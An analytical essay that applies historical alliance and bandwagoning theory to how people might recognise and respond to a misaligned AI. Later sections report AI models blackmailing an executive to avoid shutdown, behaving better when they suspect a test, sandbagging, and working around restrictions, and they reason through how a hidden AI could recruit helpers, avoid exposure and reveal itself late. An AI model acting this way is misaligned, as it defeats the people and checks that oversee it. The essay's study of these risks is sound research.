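Lukashenko took Russia's side at the start of its invasion. Many states wait longer and enter a war only when one side seems to be winning. In the seven cases below, states that did this benefited most when the war really was nearly over.

| Entrant and date | How the war looked | Promise or hope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 23 May 1915 | Open, after recent Russian victories over Austria and a new German breakthrough | Austrian land up to the Brenner Pass, Trieste, Istria and part of Dalmatia | Most of it, but little of Dalmatia |
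| Romania, 27 August 1916 | Russia had just beaten Austria badly | Transylvania, Bukovina and the Banat | Lost its capital within four months and made a separate peace in 1918 |
| Romania, 10 November 1918 | Settled, with the armistice a day away | The same lands | Transylvania, Bukovina and most of the Banat |
| Italy, 10 June 1940 | France was collapsing | A seat at the peace conference, and French land and colonies | A strip of French border, then invasion and the loss of its empire |
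| Turkey, 23 February 1945 | Germany was close to defeat | A place at the founding of the United Nations | The place |
| Argentina, 27 March 1945 | Germany was six weeks from surrender | The same | The place, despite declaring war late |
| Soviet Union, 8 August 1945 | Japan was close to defeat | Southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands, and ports and railways in Manchuria | All of it, and the occupation of northern Korea |

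Schweller counts Italy's entry in 1915 and Romania's in 1916 as piling on, but neither front was close to settled. Italy signed a secret treaty with the Allies in April 1915 and promised to fight within a month. Germany broke through the Russian lines before Italy entered. A Russian offensive persuaded Romania to join, but the offensive was slowing down by the time Romania did. Both countries responded to a victory and arrived after its momentum had gone, which is a risk for any state that waits for a victory before it negotiates and mobilises.

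Schweller also says that the Allies gave Italy "a loser's share" at Versailles, which is too harsh, since Italy gained Trieste, Istria and the land up to the Brenner. The bigger problem was that about 600,000 Italian soldiers died. Romania lost far fewer soldiers when it entered the war for the second time, but a single day of war can't have won it Transylvania. It gained Transylvania because the Austro-Hungarian empire had fallen apart, the Transylvanian Romanians voted for union, and Romanian troops moved in.

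### Mussolini's few thousand dead

Italy was Germany's ally when war began in September 1939, but it was unprepared and stayed out for nine months. For part of that time, Mussolini hoped to mediate. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and a few days later Mussolini's foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, spoke to the American ambassador, Phillips. Phillips reported in *The Ambassador in Italy (Phillips) to the Secretary of State* that Ciano said he had put the chances of Italy staying out at 50–50 a week earlier, but now thought it 90 per cent likely that Italy would fight.

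By the end of May, German tanks had reached the Channel and British troops were leaving through Dunkirk. According to HistoryNet, Mussolini told his commanders on 29 May that the war would be over by September and that Italy needed only a few thousand dead to earn a place at the peace conference and a share of the spoils. Marshal Pietro Badoglio, the chief of the general staff, objected that Italy lacked the ammunition for even a short war.

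According to Badoglio's later account, quoted in Time, Mussolini said he needed "some thousands of dead to be able to sit at the peace table". Badoglio had kept his post when Italy went to war, so he had good reason to put all the blame on Mussolini. But Ciano's changing odds are evidence from the time that the German victories brought Italy into the war. An Irish diplomatic report from before Italy's entry, printed in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, also describes Mussolini as apparently convinced that Germany would win.

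Mussolini might have gained a seat at the peace conference without entering the war. Bernabei (2020) quotes the diary of Oliver Harvey, a British diplomat, on a French plan for "buying off Italy". President Roosevelt was to tell Mussolini that the Allies would consider his claims if he stayed out, and Britain agreed to offer Italy a seat at the conference. However, if Germany won, Hitler would decide who attended, so the Allied promise mattered less to Mussolini as he became more certain of a German victory.

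Italy declared war on 10 June 1940. France asked for an armistice a week later, and the Italian army launched its main attack in the Alps only after that. More than 600 Italian soldiers died, and the army advanced a few kilometres. Hitler had defeated France without Italian help and owed Mussolini little. He did not back Mussolini's larger claims, because he wanted to keep the French fleet and colonies from going over to Britain.

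France fell, as Mussolini had expected, but Britain fought on, so the peace conference never met. About a third of Italy's merchant fleet was outside the Mediterranean when he declared war, and Italy immediately lost the use of those ships. Greece repelled an Italian invasion that autumn. British forces captured about 130,000 Italian soldiers in North Africa over the winter, and Italy lost Ethiopia in 1941.

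All these defeats came before the United States entered the war or were nearly complete by then, although Schweller blames Italy's ruin on the American entry. American power did make recovery very unlikely. In 1943 the Allies invaded Italy, the king dismissed Mussolini and Germany occupied much of the country. More than 400,000 Italians died in the war. Under the 1947 peace treaty, Italy lost its colonies and most of Istria and had to pay $360 million in reparations.

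### The Soviet war against Japan

Stalin agreed at the Yalta conference in February 1945 to fight Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered. Roosevelt and Churchill promised him the gains listed in the table. American commanders still expected to invade Japan, and they wanted Soviet troops to tie down the Japanese army in Manchuria.

The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August 1945, exactly three months after the German surrender and two days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. The two countries still had a neutrality pact. According to an editors' note in the US State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Caffery)*, Moscow had renounced the pact in April, but its terms kept it in force for another year. About 1.5 million Soviet soldiers overran Manchuria, and some 12,000 of them died.

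Stalin had two advantages over Mussolini. He secured his terms in February, when the Americans still badly wanted his help, and fought in August, when there was almost no risk of losing. He also had an army that could take most of what he wanted. Later in August, when Japan had agreed to surrender and the Americans no longer needed his help, he asked to occupy part of Hokkaido, one of Japan's main islands, and President Truman refused.

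Soviet help still had some value in August. Japanese leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate a better peace, and the Soviet attack ended that hope. Historians still dispute whether the attack or the atomic bombs did more to bring about Japan's surrender.

### Declaring war to avoid being left out

Some late entrants join to escape punishment rather than to gain spoils. Schweller's example is Turkey, which wanted to stay neutral until the Allies pressed it to declare war.

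The pressure came from a rule the Allies adopted at Yalta for the founding conference of the United Nations. According to CVCE's *Protocol of Proceedings*, they would invite the states that belonged to their wartime coalition on 8 February 1945, and the "Associated Nations" that declared war on the common enemy by 1 March. The American telegram about the invitations named Turkey as an Associated Nation.

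Governments responded quickly. The United Nations yearbook lists eleven states that signed the coalition's declaration between 7 February and 1 March, three of them on the last day. Time wrote that seats "sold like hot cakes" and wondered whether Russia would ask to see the list of Peru's war dead.

The seat was a reward as well as a way to escape punishment, but Turkey's later conduct fits Schweller's reading. Turkey sent no troops and took no land, as you would expect of a state that wanted only to stay on good terms with the winners. Its declaration of war did little for its relations with the Soviet Union, which renounced the two countries' friendship treaty less than a month later.

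The punishment was milder than it had looked in February. Argentina declared war almost four weeks after the deadline. According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, the conference still invited it, along with newly liberated Denmark and two Soviet republics. Iceland refused to declare war and missed the conference, but joined the United Nations in November 1946, as did neutral Sweden. Spain, whose government had sympathised with Hitler, had to wait until 1955. A threat like this can work even if the winners later relax it, because governments have to decide before they know how strict the winners will be.

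States have also joined a winning side because they feared one of its members. According to Schweller, China entered the First World War in 1917 to get British and French protection against Japan, which was already on the Allied side. But the peace conference gave Japan Germany's rights in the Chinese province of Shandong, and China refused to sign the treaty.

### What the statistics say about joining

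Most states stay out of most wars. In *Choosing Sides in Wars* (1979), Michael Altfeld and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita tried to predict which states would enter. Liebel (2012), in *Endogenous Information and Inter-state War Expansion*, describes their data as 2,167 cases between 1816 and 1965 in which a state could have entered a war. States entered in only 44 of those cases, or about 2 per cent.

Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita assumed that a state considers which side it wants to win, how much its own strength would change the result, and whether others are likely to join. They inferred which side a state preferred from how closely its alliances matched each side's. In their model, a state fights where it can make the most difference, so it has little reason to join a side that is already likely to win.

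The model did best for states after 1945 that were already allied to one of the belligerents. It correctly predicted whether they would join, and on which side, in 130 of 144 cases, or about 90 per cent. That accuracy is less impressive if most of these states stayed out. In the full set of cases, a forecast that no state would join would have been right 98 per cent of the time.

The study also counted only states that entered a war within two months of its start, because it had no data on how the fighting changed afterwards. None of the entrants in the table would qualify. The study is therefore better evidence about early partners than about states that wait to see who is winning.

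Randolph Siverson and Harvey Starr (1990) studied the same period without the two-month limit. In their data, as Liebel reports them, the chance that a state would join was about 2.5 per cent. It was about 30 per cent for a minor power with both a defensive alliance and a shared border with a belligerent, and about 10 per cent for a major power in the same position. The lower figure for major powers is odd if strength makes joining easier. One possible reason is that a weak state next to a war expects the war to reach it anyway.

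Scholars have disagreed about whether one state's entry into a war makes others more likely to join. In Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita's model, a state is less likely to fight if it expects others to do so, while Yamamoto and Bremer found that one major power's entry made entry by others more likely. Kim (1991) argued that both can be true, because a state may stay out when it expects others to do the fighting, then reconsider if more of them join than it expected. Shirkey (2009), whom Liebel discusses, similarly found that outside states were more likely to enter in the months after a surprising event, a pattern that Italy's entry in 1940 fits well.

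The results on which side states choose are mixed. *When and Whom to Join* (Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer, 2013) studied disputes between 1816 and 2001. According to Liebel's summary, it found that stronger outsiders tended to help the target of an attack, which looks more like balancing. Ruggiero's finding that countries bandwagon seems to conflict with this, but he had to assign states that stayed out to one side or the other, based on their alliances and rivalries. His result therefore concerns states that already lean towards the strong side and does not show that others change sides to join it.

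Aydin (2008) found in *Choosing Sides* that between 1870 and 2001, states tended to help their trading partners in disputes and to stay out when they had important trade with both sides. These states were protecting income they already had, so their choices provide little evidence about the appeal of joining a winner.

Stacy Haldi (2003) argued that states joined wars for plunder only before 1803, when armies were small and a state could do so without risking its existence. Afterwards, in her view, defeat became so damaging that states joined only to balance against a threat. But Italy, Romania and the Soviet Union all joined wars for territory in the twentieth century, so her dividing line is much too sharp. Ruggiero's work suggests one reason states are still tempted to join for gain. He estimates that in the nineteenth century everyone on the winning side tended to benefit from a victory,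 while since the Cold War almost all the spoils have gone to those who fought. Mussolini already assumed that a state had to fight to share the spoils when he said he needed a few thousand dead.

### The joiner's dilemma

A state that joins a war early may be backing the loser. Waiting until the outcome is clear is safe, but by then the winner hardly needs the help. In an invented example of this tradeoff, victory is worth 1,000 to the leading side, which will reward a joiner with up to the value of its help. If that help raises the side's chance of winning by ten percentage points, it is worth 100. If the side loses anyway, the joiner suffers too.

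| Chance of victory without and with the joiner | Value of its help | Joiner's average gain if defeat costs it 100 | Joiner's average gain if defeat costs it 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 → 60 per cent | 100 | 60 | −20 |
| 80 → 85 per cent | 50 | 35 | 5 |
| 98 → 99 per cent | 10 | 9 | 7 |

A state with little to lose does best by joining early, while one with a lot to lose should wait and accept a small reward. The example leaves out losses from the fighting itself, which are another reason to wait, and it assumes that the winner delivers the reward it promised. In Robert Powell's formal model, *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (2017), the outsider may also value being on the winning side for its own sake, and it may gain or suffer from the fighting while it lasts.

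People who considered helping a misaligned AI would face much the same choice, because early on others could still stop the AI and punish its helpers. Stalin solved this problem by agreeing on his reward early and helping late. That would be hard for the AI's helpers to copy, because they would have to rely on its promise, while Stalin could have seized most of his reward himself.

On 19 June 1940, two days after France asked for an armistice, the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco offered to enter the war on Germany's side in return for Gibraltar and a large part of French North Africa. Germany thought it had nearly won and made no commitment. By October, Britain was still fighting and Hitler wanted Spanish help to take Gibraltar, but he would not promise Franco the French colonies. Franco never declared war, and he ruled Spain until he died in 1975.

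## Would people recognise a misaligned AI as a threat in time?

People cannot join or resist a dangerous power until they notice it, and they may notice it late. Franco knew in 1940 which power was rising and roughly what it wanted, but Britain and France had responded slowly to Hitler despite years of evidence about him.

### Britain and France in the 1930s

The political scientist Robert Kaufman argued that this slow response counted against Walt's theory. He blamed it on democratic politics, which he thought delays and weakens balancing. Schweller reports that Kaufman considered 1930s Europe a case the theory should easily explain, because the danger from Germany was so plain. Walt replied that Hitler's aims were still ambiguous before the Munich agreement of September 1938.

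Records from London and Paris support part of each argument. In April 1938 Édouard Daladier, the prime minister of France, warned British leaders that Hitler intended to wipe out Czechoslovakia and would not stop there. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, was not convinced. The two leaders had much the same evidence, so it was possible to recognise Hitler's aims by then, though they were still ambiguous enough for a government to doubt.

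Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), argue that doubts about Germany's strength did more harm than doubts about its intentions. They reason that a government can prepare a response of the right size without being sure of its opponent's intentions, but not without knowing its opponent's strength. The French made large errors in estimating Germany's strength in 1938.

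| German forces in 1938 | French estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 116 | 72 |
| Front-line aircraft | 2,760 | 1,669 |
| Aircraft of modern design | 85 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Aircraft built per month | 1,000 | 450 |

The head of the French air force expected to lose all his planes within fifteen days of going to war. In Britain, the head of Fighter Command had said in 1937 that bombing London could bring defeat within a fortnight. Meanwhile, Germany's generals were warning Hitler that he risked a serious defeat. His plan to invade Czechoslovakia left only ten divisions in the west to face 56 French ones, and his engineers had finished 1,000 of the 10,000 bunkers meant to protect the border.

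Leaders who did not want to fight also had a reason to believe pessimistic estimates. Daladier told the British that the political situation determined the military one. Savic and Shirkey accept that France might not have fought even with better estimates. Their argument fits France better than Britain, where Chamberlain doubted Britain's chances but was also unsure of Hitler's aims.

Both governments were more inclined to postpone resistance than to leave it to each other. The French cabinet believed France needed at least eighteen months of rearmament to catch up in the air. The delay did help Britain, which had one squadron of Spitfires, its best fighter, in September 1938 and nineteen by the summer of 1940. But Germany also used the time to take over Czechoslovakia's arms factories, and Czech-built tanks helped it defeat France. Waiting helps defenders only if they gain strength faster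 than the threat does.

### Why governments put off a costly response

The political scientist David Edelstein found that such delays are common. In Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), an interview about his book *Over the Horizon* (2017), he says he found a lot of cooperation early in relationships between rising and declining powers, though scholars expect such powers to become rivals. He attributes this to leaders' time horizons, meaning how much they value the near future compared with the distant future. Cooperating with a rising power brings benefits now, while the danger is uncertain and years away.

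Whether a government acts can depend on how far away the danger is, as an invented example shows. Acting now would cost the government 80 units and remove a 30 per cent chance of losing 1,000 in ten years, an expected loss of 300. If the government discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year, that loss is worth about 105 today, so it acts. If it discounts them by 20 per cent a year, the loss is worth about 32, so it waits. But if the danger were only three years away, the loss would be worth about 154 even at the higher rate, and the government would act.

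Edelstein's main modern case is China. According to Good Authority, after 2001 the United States focused on terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and economic cooperation with China suited it. China meanwhile hid its long-term intentions until it was more capable, because a more aggressive policy would have raised alarm. American leaders were thinking about the next few years and Chinese leaders about the next few decades, so both could see the same trade as a good deal.

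The Modern War Institute's book review *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon* objects that Edelstein gives no way to measure a leader's time horizon. Without one, you could explain any cooperation by saying the leader must have been short-sighted. The review also notes that he builds on earlier research about whether leaders think a rising power's intentions can still change. A government that hopes to make its future rival friendlier has a further reason to cooperate. AI developers have a similar reason to continue with a system that misbehaves, since they can hope more training will correct it.

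Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) looks to domestic politics for the causes of delay. He calls the problem underbalancing, which means responding too weakly, or not at all, to a real threat. According to E-International Relations, he applies the term only if the aggressor cannot be appeased and the state's own efforts are needed to stop it. So a small state is not underbalancing if it stays out of a coalition that would win without it.

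He gives four causes. Leaders may disagree about whether there is a threat, or they may be too divided by their own rivalries to act together. These two mostly affect a state's willingness to balance. The other two, a divided society and a government that might fall, mostly affect its ability to raise money and soldiers. Interwar France had all four problems. British leaders refused to risk their control of domestic politics for greater security abroad, and Chamberlain had staked his political success on peace.

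E-International Relations doubts that Schweller overcomes the problem of hindsight. Schweller concedes that inferring intentions from behaviour is "a very tricky business" at the time, and he warns that overestimating a threat can also do harm. A rising state with limited aims may become a dangerous enemy if others treat it as one. So a government that delays may be making a reasonable judgement that later turns out badly, and historians study such cases more than the others.

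All four causes could delay a response to AI. Officials already disagree about how dangerous it is, and some worry more about a rival country's AI than about their own. Many people would also have a reason to argue against restricting a useful system. A government whose popularity depended on growth from AI might find that growth almost as hard to give up as Chamberlain found peace.

### An AI's power is partly visible

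Walt's theory divides a threat into aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and aggressive intentions, which helps to identify what people would have to notice. People can observe some of an AI's power. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

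If the length of the tasks an AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year and 32-fold in the eighteen months that the French cabinet wanted for rearmament. An AI's power over people also depends on what it controls. But a government that waited eighteen months to respond would probably face a much more capable system, and would need defences that had improved as quickly.

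The speed of AI progress could also discourage the kind of delay Edelstein describes. The leaders he describes put off action because the danger is distant, and people who see AI improving every few months may stop thinking of the danger as distant. This would lead them to act sooner only if they already believed that a more capable AI was dangerous.

Proximity may not alarm people the way Walt expected it to alarm states. An AI that handles a company's email and runs its servers is closer than any foreign army, but this may reassure people, because they use the AI every day and it mostly helps them.

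Offensive capability is harder to judge. Savic and Shirkey put military measures on a scale from purely defensive to purely offensive, with fortifications near one end and a tank division near the other. An AI that is good at finding flaws in software could be at either end, because defenders can repair the flaws it finds and attackers can exploit them. To judge how threatening that ability is, people would have to know how the AI intends to use it.

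### Its intentions are much harder to see

Savic and Shirkey point out that hostile and harmless challengers both have reason to say they mean no harm, so you can learn little from their assurances. Even a sincere promise may not last, because a government can change its mind or be replaced. An AI's good behaviour is similarly uninformative, because a system that wanted to help people would behave well in tests, and so would a misaligned system that expected its developers to retrain it or shut it down for behaving badly. Developers also replace their models often, so evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

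Christiano thinks small failures would not necessarily grow steadily into large ones, because a system caught cheating might either stop or cheat more carefully. Its developers would see fewer incidents in both cases, so they could not tell from the decline whether it had stopped.

Researchers have found that current AI models behave differently when they think people are testing them. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs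 in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested.

The gap is large, but the researchers sorted the runs by the model's statements, and another factor may have affected both its statements and its choices. A second study gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues trained OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly in a test. After this training, o3's rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

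The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed that reasoning, awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. The study also matters for judging an AI's power, because a model that does badly on purpose looks weaker than it is.

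These results make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Suppose you think an AI has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. A well-behaved AI would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one that recognised the test would pass 90 per cent of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to about 9.5 per cent.

Anthropic has also reported misbehaviour outside staged scenarios. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) says that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

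None of this shows that any of these systems planned to take over. A model that gets around a restriction to finish its task may have no goal beyond that task. The blackmail study used a constructed scenario in which the model had few other ways to avoid being shut down. The evidence does show that models can recognise many tests and act on that knowledge, an ability a misaligned system would need in order to hide.

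People can sometimes protect themselves from an AI without knowing its intentions. Savic and Shirkey give the example of the 1987 treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. President Reagan never trusted Soviet intentions, but the treaty let each side check what the other was doing. Developers can similarly limit what an AI can access and inspect its work, whether or not they trust it. But they then have to trust the inspection, which may depend on other AI systems.

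### A hidden AI has no open side to join

A misaligned AI that hid its aims would have trouble attracting followers the way rising states have. Bavaria could join Napoleon because it knew that he wanted to dominate Germany and what he would give in return. Japan could bet on a German victory because everyone could see the German army winning. An AI pretending to be a loyal assistant could not publicly offer a share of the spoils or claim to be the future ruler of the world without exposing itself.

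Most of its early helpers would therefore be people it had deceived. Others might campaign openly for AI systems to have more independence, out of conviction or because they would profit from it. They would be taking a side in a political argument but would not be knowingly helping a takeover.

The AI could try to recruit a few people in secret, but anyone it approached might report it. If each person had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, approaching five people would carry a 23 per cent chance of exposure, and approaching twenty would carry a 64 per cent chance. A willing recruit might also be part of a test staged by the AI's developers, and the person approached might reasonably suspect that the offer was a test or a fraud. The AI could reduce these risks by choosing people carefully and revealing little at first, but that would limit how quickly it could find people who would knowingly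 help it.

If few people knowingly helped an AI at this stage, we could infer little about what they would do later, because they might be unwilling to join or might not know that there was anything to join.

### If the AI reveals itself late

On Fiammenghi's security curve, a rising power provokes resistance during one stage of its growth. An AI that stayed hidden until it was strong could skip much of that stage. People would learn that it was hostile and how much it controlled at about the same time. They might then decide that opposing it was hopeless, and those who had never wanted to help it would have to choose between submitting and hiding.

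People might also overestimate the AI, as the French overestimated Germany. In 1938 that error affected other countries too. France asked several governments for help defending Czechoslovakia, but many of them doubted that France would fight, partly because it had done nothing when Germany occupied the Rhineland. A Romanian minister asked how France could defend his country if it had not been able to defend itself then.

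Poland's foreign minister, Józef Beck, promised to fight Germany if France did, but he did not expect France to fight. He planned to use the crisis to take the Czechoslovak district of Teschen, which Poland occupied in October 1938. Savic and Shirkey treat this as bandwagoning by a government that had concluded no effective coalition would form. Eleven months later, Germany invaded Poland. An AI's opponents could become discouraged in the same way if earlier warnings had passed without a response, because each would expect the others to give in.

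A late revelation could also unite people who had been divided. Francisco Solano López, the ruler of Paraguay, went to war with Brazil in 1864 and soon attacked Argentina. According to E-International Relations, both countries had been too divided to balance against Paraguay properly, and López thought Argentina was as weak as it had been a few years earlier. His attacks gave his enemies a reason to cooperate, and Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay defeated him by 1870. Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (Princeton University Press) uses the war as one of the tests of his theory.

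Brazil and Argentina could recover from a late start against Paraguay because together they were much larger and the war lasted more than five years. People who discovered a hostile AI late would likewise need to control enough computers, weapons and essential services without its help, and have time to use them before it could take them over too.

### If incidents come first

People may get a clear warning much earlier than this. Christiano thinks that if the dangers he describes are real, researchers will probably find clear experimental evidence of them in advance. The first systems that tried to deceive people might be bad at it, and developers would have many chances to catch them in tests. Much of the public is already wary of AI, so even a failed attempt to seize control might produce strong support for restrictions.

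An incident can change minds when it contradicts the explanation a rising power has given for its earlier actions, as happened in Britain when German troops entered Prague in March 1939. Until then, Hitler had said that he wanted to bring Germans into one state, and the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland all had German-speaking populations. That aim could not explain taking Prague, because the Czechs were not Germans. Before the end of the month, Britain had promised to defend Poland, although it had refused to fight for Czechoslovakia six months earlier.

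Most AI incidents so far have been more like the Rhineland, because they have a plausible innocent explanation. Suppose again that you think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI is misaligned. An incident that would occur 60 per cent of the time with a misaligned AI and 40 per cent with a merely unreliable one should raise your estimate to about 14 per cent. An incident that would occur 30 per cent of the time with a misaligned AI and 1 per cent with an unreliable one should raise it to about 77 per cent. A long series of minor failures could alarm people less than a single incident with no innocent explanation, and might even lead them to expect such failures and ignore them.

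If developers respond to an incident only by training the system to stop the behaviour they caught, they may end up with a system that hides it better. They would learn more by finding out why it happened and checking whether the system did the same thing when it had no sign that anyone was watching.

People would also have to find incidents quickly. In July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, because the website had marked it as spam. But at the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks AI models can do grows by almost half in two months.

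## Can a theory about states be applied to people and factions?

Even if people recognised a hostile AI in time, most would not face the choice that Britain and France faced in 1939. A person has no army, can't change the outcome of a war alone and lives under a government that punishes treason. Unlike a rising state, a rising AI may also be able to copy itself and may soon need nothing that people can offer.

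### How people differ from states

Conquest has permanently eliminated very few states since 1945, and a state that loses a war can usually recover. But a violent power can kill a person within hours for resisting, which makes people more likely than states to submit. In Waltz's theory, states resist the strongest power because of what it might do after it wins. That matters less to someone who expects to be killed this week for refusing. However, Waltz assumes that states put survival first, and people do not always do so. Some will die for their children, their religion or their country, and they may keep resisting after a government would have negotiated.

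Hiding is much easier for a person than for a state. Belgium could not get out of the way of the German army in 1914 or 1940, but most Belgians could keep quiet and go on working. When hiding is easy, people are less likely to join a rising power or to resist it openly. An AI that controlled phones, cameras and payments could take this option away, and more people would then have to choose a side.

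Most people also know that they can't affect the outcome, so they are more tempted than a great power to leave resistance to others. A reward for joining goes only to the person who joins, which favours joining over resisting. But because most people have so little influence, the AI has little reason to offer them anything. A few people, such as the manager of a large data centre, could matter as much as a small state.

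The law makes people less likely to join a rising AI. No authority punishes a state for changing sides, but a government can imprison a citizen who helps its enemy. It can also tax and conscript people who would rather leave the fighting to others. A government can do this only while it controls the courts and the police. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of Norway executed members of the resistance. After the liberation, Norway executed Vidkun Quisling, who had led the collaborating government. Someone deciding whether to help an AI would have to guess who will run the courts in a few years, so beliefs about who will win may matter even more to people than to states.

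### What armed groups do in civil wars

Armed groups in civil wars fall between states and individuals. They command fighters and often territory, but a rival can destroy them completely, and no working government enforces their agreements. *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (Christia, 2012) covers 53 civil wars that each had several warring groups and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Groups changed alliances at least once in 45 of the wars and at least three times in 27. In the average war, alliances shifted about once every three years, and 46 per cent of the original groups split or had a faction seize control. Christia also interviewed dozens of political leaders and warlords during two years of research in Afghanistan and Bosnia, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*.

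Christia concluded that leaders choose allies according to relative power, not shared religion, language or ethnicity, and then look for something they have in common with those allies to justify the choice. Each group wants to belong to a coalition large enough to win but small enough that the group gets a good share of power afterwards. Each group also fears its own partners, because nobody can force a stronger ally to share power once the war is over.

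If three groups have 45, 30 and 25 per cent of the fighting strength, any two of them can beat the third. When the winners divide power in proportion to their strength, the smallest group gets 36 per cent by joining the largest and 45 per cent by joining the middle one. The middle group would also be less able to turn on it later. The two weaker groups should therefore combine. If the largest group had 60 per cent, no coalition could beat it and the others would have to reach an agreement with it. Christia expects groups to bandwagon only when one of them looks likely to win outright, as in this second case.

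Afghan commanders both joined the Taliban and fought them. In May 1997 Abdul Malik, an Uzbek leader in the alliance defending the north, agreed to share power with the Taliban and let them into Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later he decided that his group would get less power than he had hoped, so he joined forces with two other ethnic groups and drove the Taliban out. By the autumn of 1998 the Taliban held almost 90 per cent of the country, and many factions had gone over to them. But the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud went on fighting when others in a similar position defected, so commanders' expectations about who would win do not explain every choice.

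Bosnia fits the theory less well. In a published debate about the book, McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (2013), Costantino Pischedda pointed out that Bosnia's Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994. The Serbs were the strongest side then, so the other two should have allied against them. Christia replied that regional balances of power had become more important than the national one. She may be right, but the theory is hard to refute without a rule for when the regional balance matters more.

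Pischedda also objected that a coalition only just large enough to win will take longer to win and could lose after one piece of bad luck. Christia answered that winning as the weaker partner can be worse than a longer war, because the stronger partner may destroy the weaker one. In *Who Joins and Who Fights?*, Steinwand and Metternich (2020) start from much the same trade-off between pooling strength and risking a poor share of the spoils, and report considerable support for their model.

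Another reviewer, Zachariah Mampilly, thought Christia paid too little attention to ordinary fighters. In 2004 a commander known as Karuna broke with the Tamil Tigers, a separatist movement in Sri Lanka, and sided with the government. Many Tamils from his own region stayed with the Tigers, and a substantial number of fighters deserted him. Soldiers and engineers might likewise refuse to follow a president or chief executive who sided with an AI.

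Christia found that alliances changed less often in wars where a strong government faced weak rebels. At least at first, people facing a rising AI would be closer to that situation than to Afghanistan in the 1990s.

### When an enemy makes the better ally

Armed groups often ally with groups they have reason to distrust. Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, cite a finding that about 75 per cent of rebel alliances were between groups that had fought each other or had opposing ideologies. Their model, which helps explain this, has three players who each divide their resources between fighting and production. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all the resources used for fighting, and the winners take what the losers have left. Allies may also end up fighting each other.

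Allies who distrust each other arm more heavily, since each may need the weapons against the other, and this makes them more likely to defeat their common enemy. But a weak player allied with a strong rival has to spend heavily on arms and is very vulnerable if the alliance breaks down. Niou and Zeigler conclude that it is generally better to "bandwagon with friends but to balance with enemies".

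In their main example, two weak players each have 30 per cent of all resources and a strong player has 40 per cent. The table shows the percentage of all resources that one weak player can expect to end up with under their formula.

| Risk of fighting the other weak player if allied with it | Risk of fighting the strong player if allied with it | Result of balancing | Result of bandwagoning |
|---|---|---|---|
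| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| 95 per cent | 0 per cent | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Niou and Zeigler discuss the first two cases and say that the weak player should bandwagon in the second, but by their formula, balancing is still slightly better there. Bandwagoning is better only when the risk from the strong partner is below about 2 per cent. The strong partner therefore has to be almost certain to be friendly, and nobody could be that sure of an AI whose motives can't be checked.

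The model leaves out hiding and assumes that every player has enough resources to affect the result, so it applies much better to governments and large companies than to individuals. It is fairly encouraging for those larger players, because it suggests that governments that distrust each other could still be effective allies against an AI.

### How an AI differs from a rising state

Napoleon needed German soldiers and German rulers to hold Germany, but an AI that needs more workers may be able to run more copies of itself. Those copies would make human helpers less useful, so fewer people would get an offer worth accepting. They would also make the AI harder to destroy, which weakens the case for resisting. But copies need chips and electricity, which people still supply. Modified copies might also develop different goals, and the AIs could then split as armed groups do.

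*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models what happens as an AI comes to depend less on people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most what their cooperation adds to its output. If it could produce 90 per cent as much without them, it would leave them no more than 10 per cent of all resources. If they could also destroy 8 per cent of its potential output, they could demand up to 18 per cent. Once people can neither help nor harm the AI, only its concern for them will keep them as well off as they were before AI.

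Even while an AI needs people, most of them may have little to bargain with. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The only maker of an essential chip could therefore demand far more than one of ten thousand equally good technicians. So as an AI became more independent, fewer people would join it for gain, while more might submit out of fear. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will need people less, but does not claim to have proved it.

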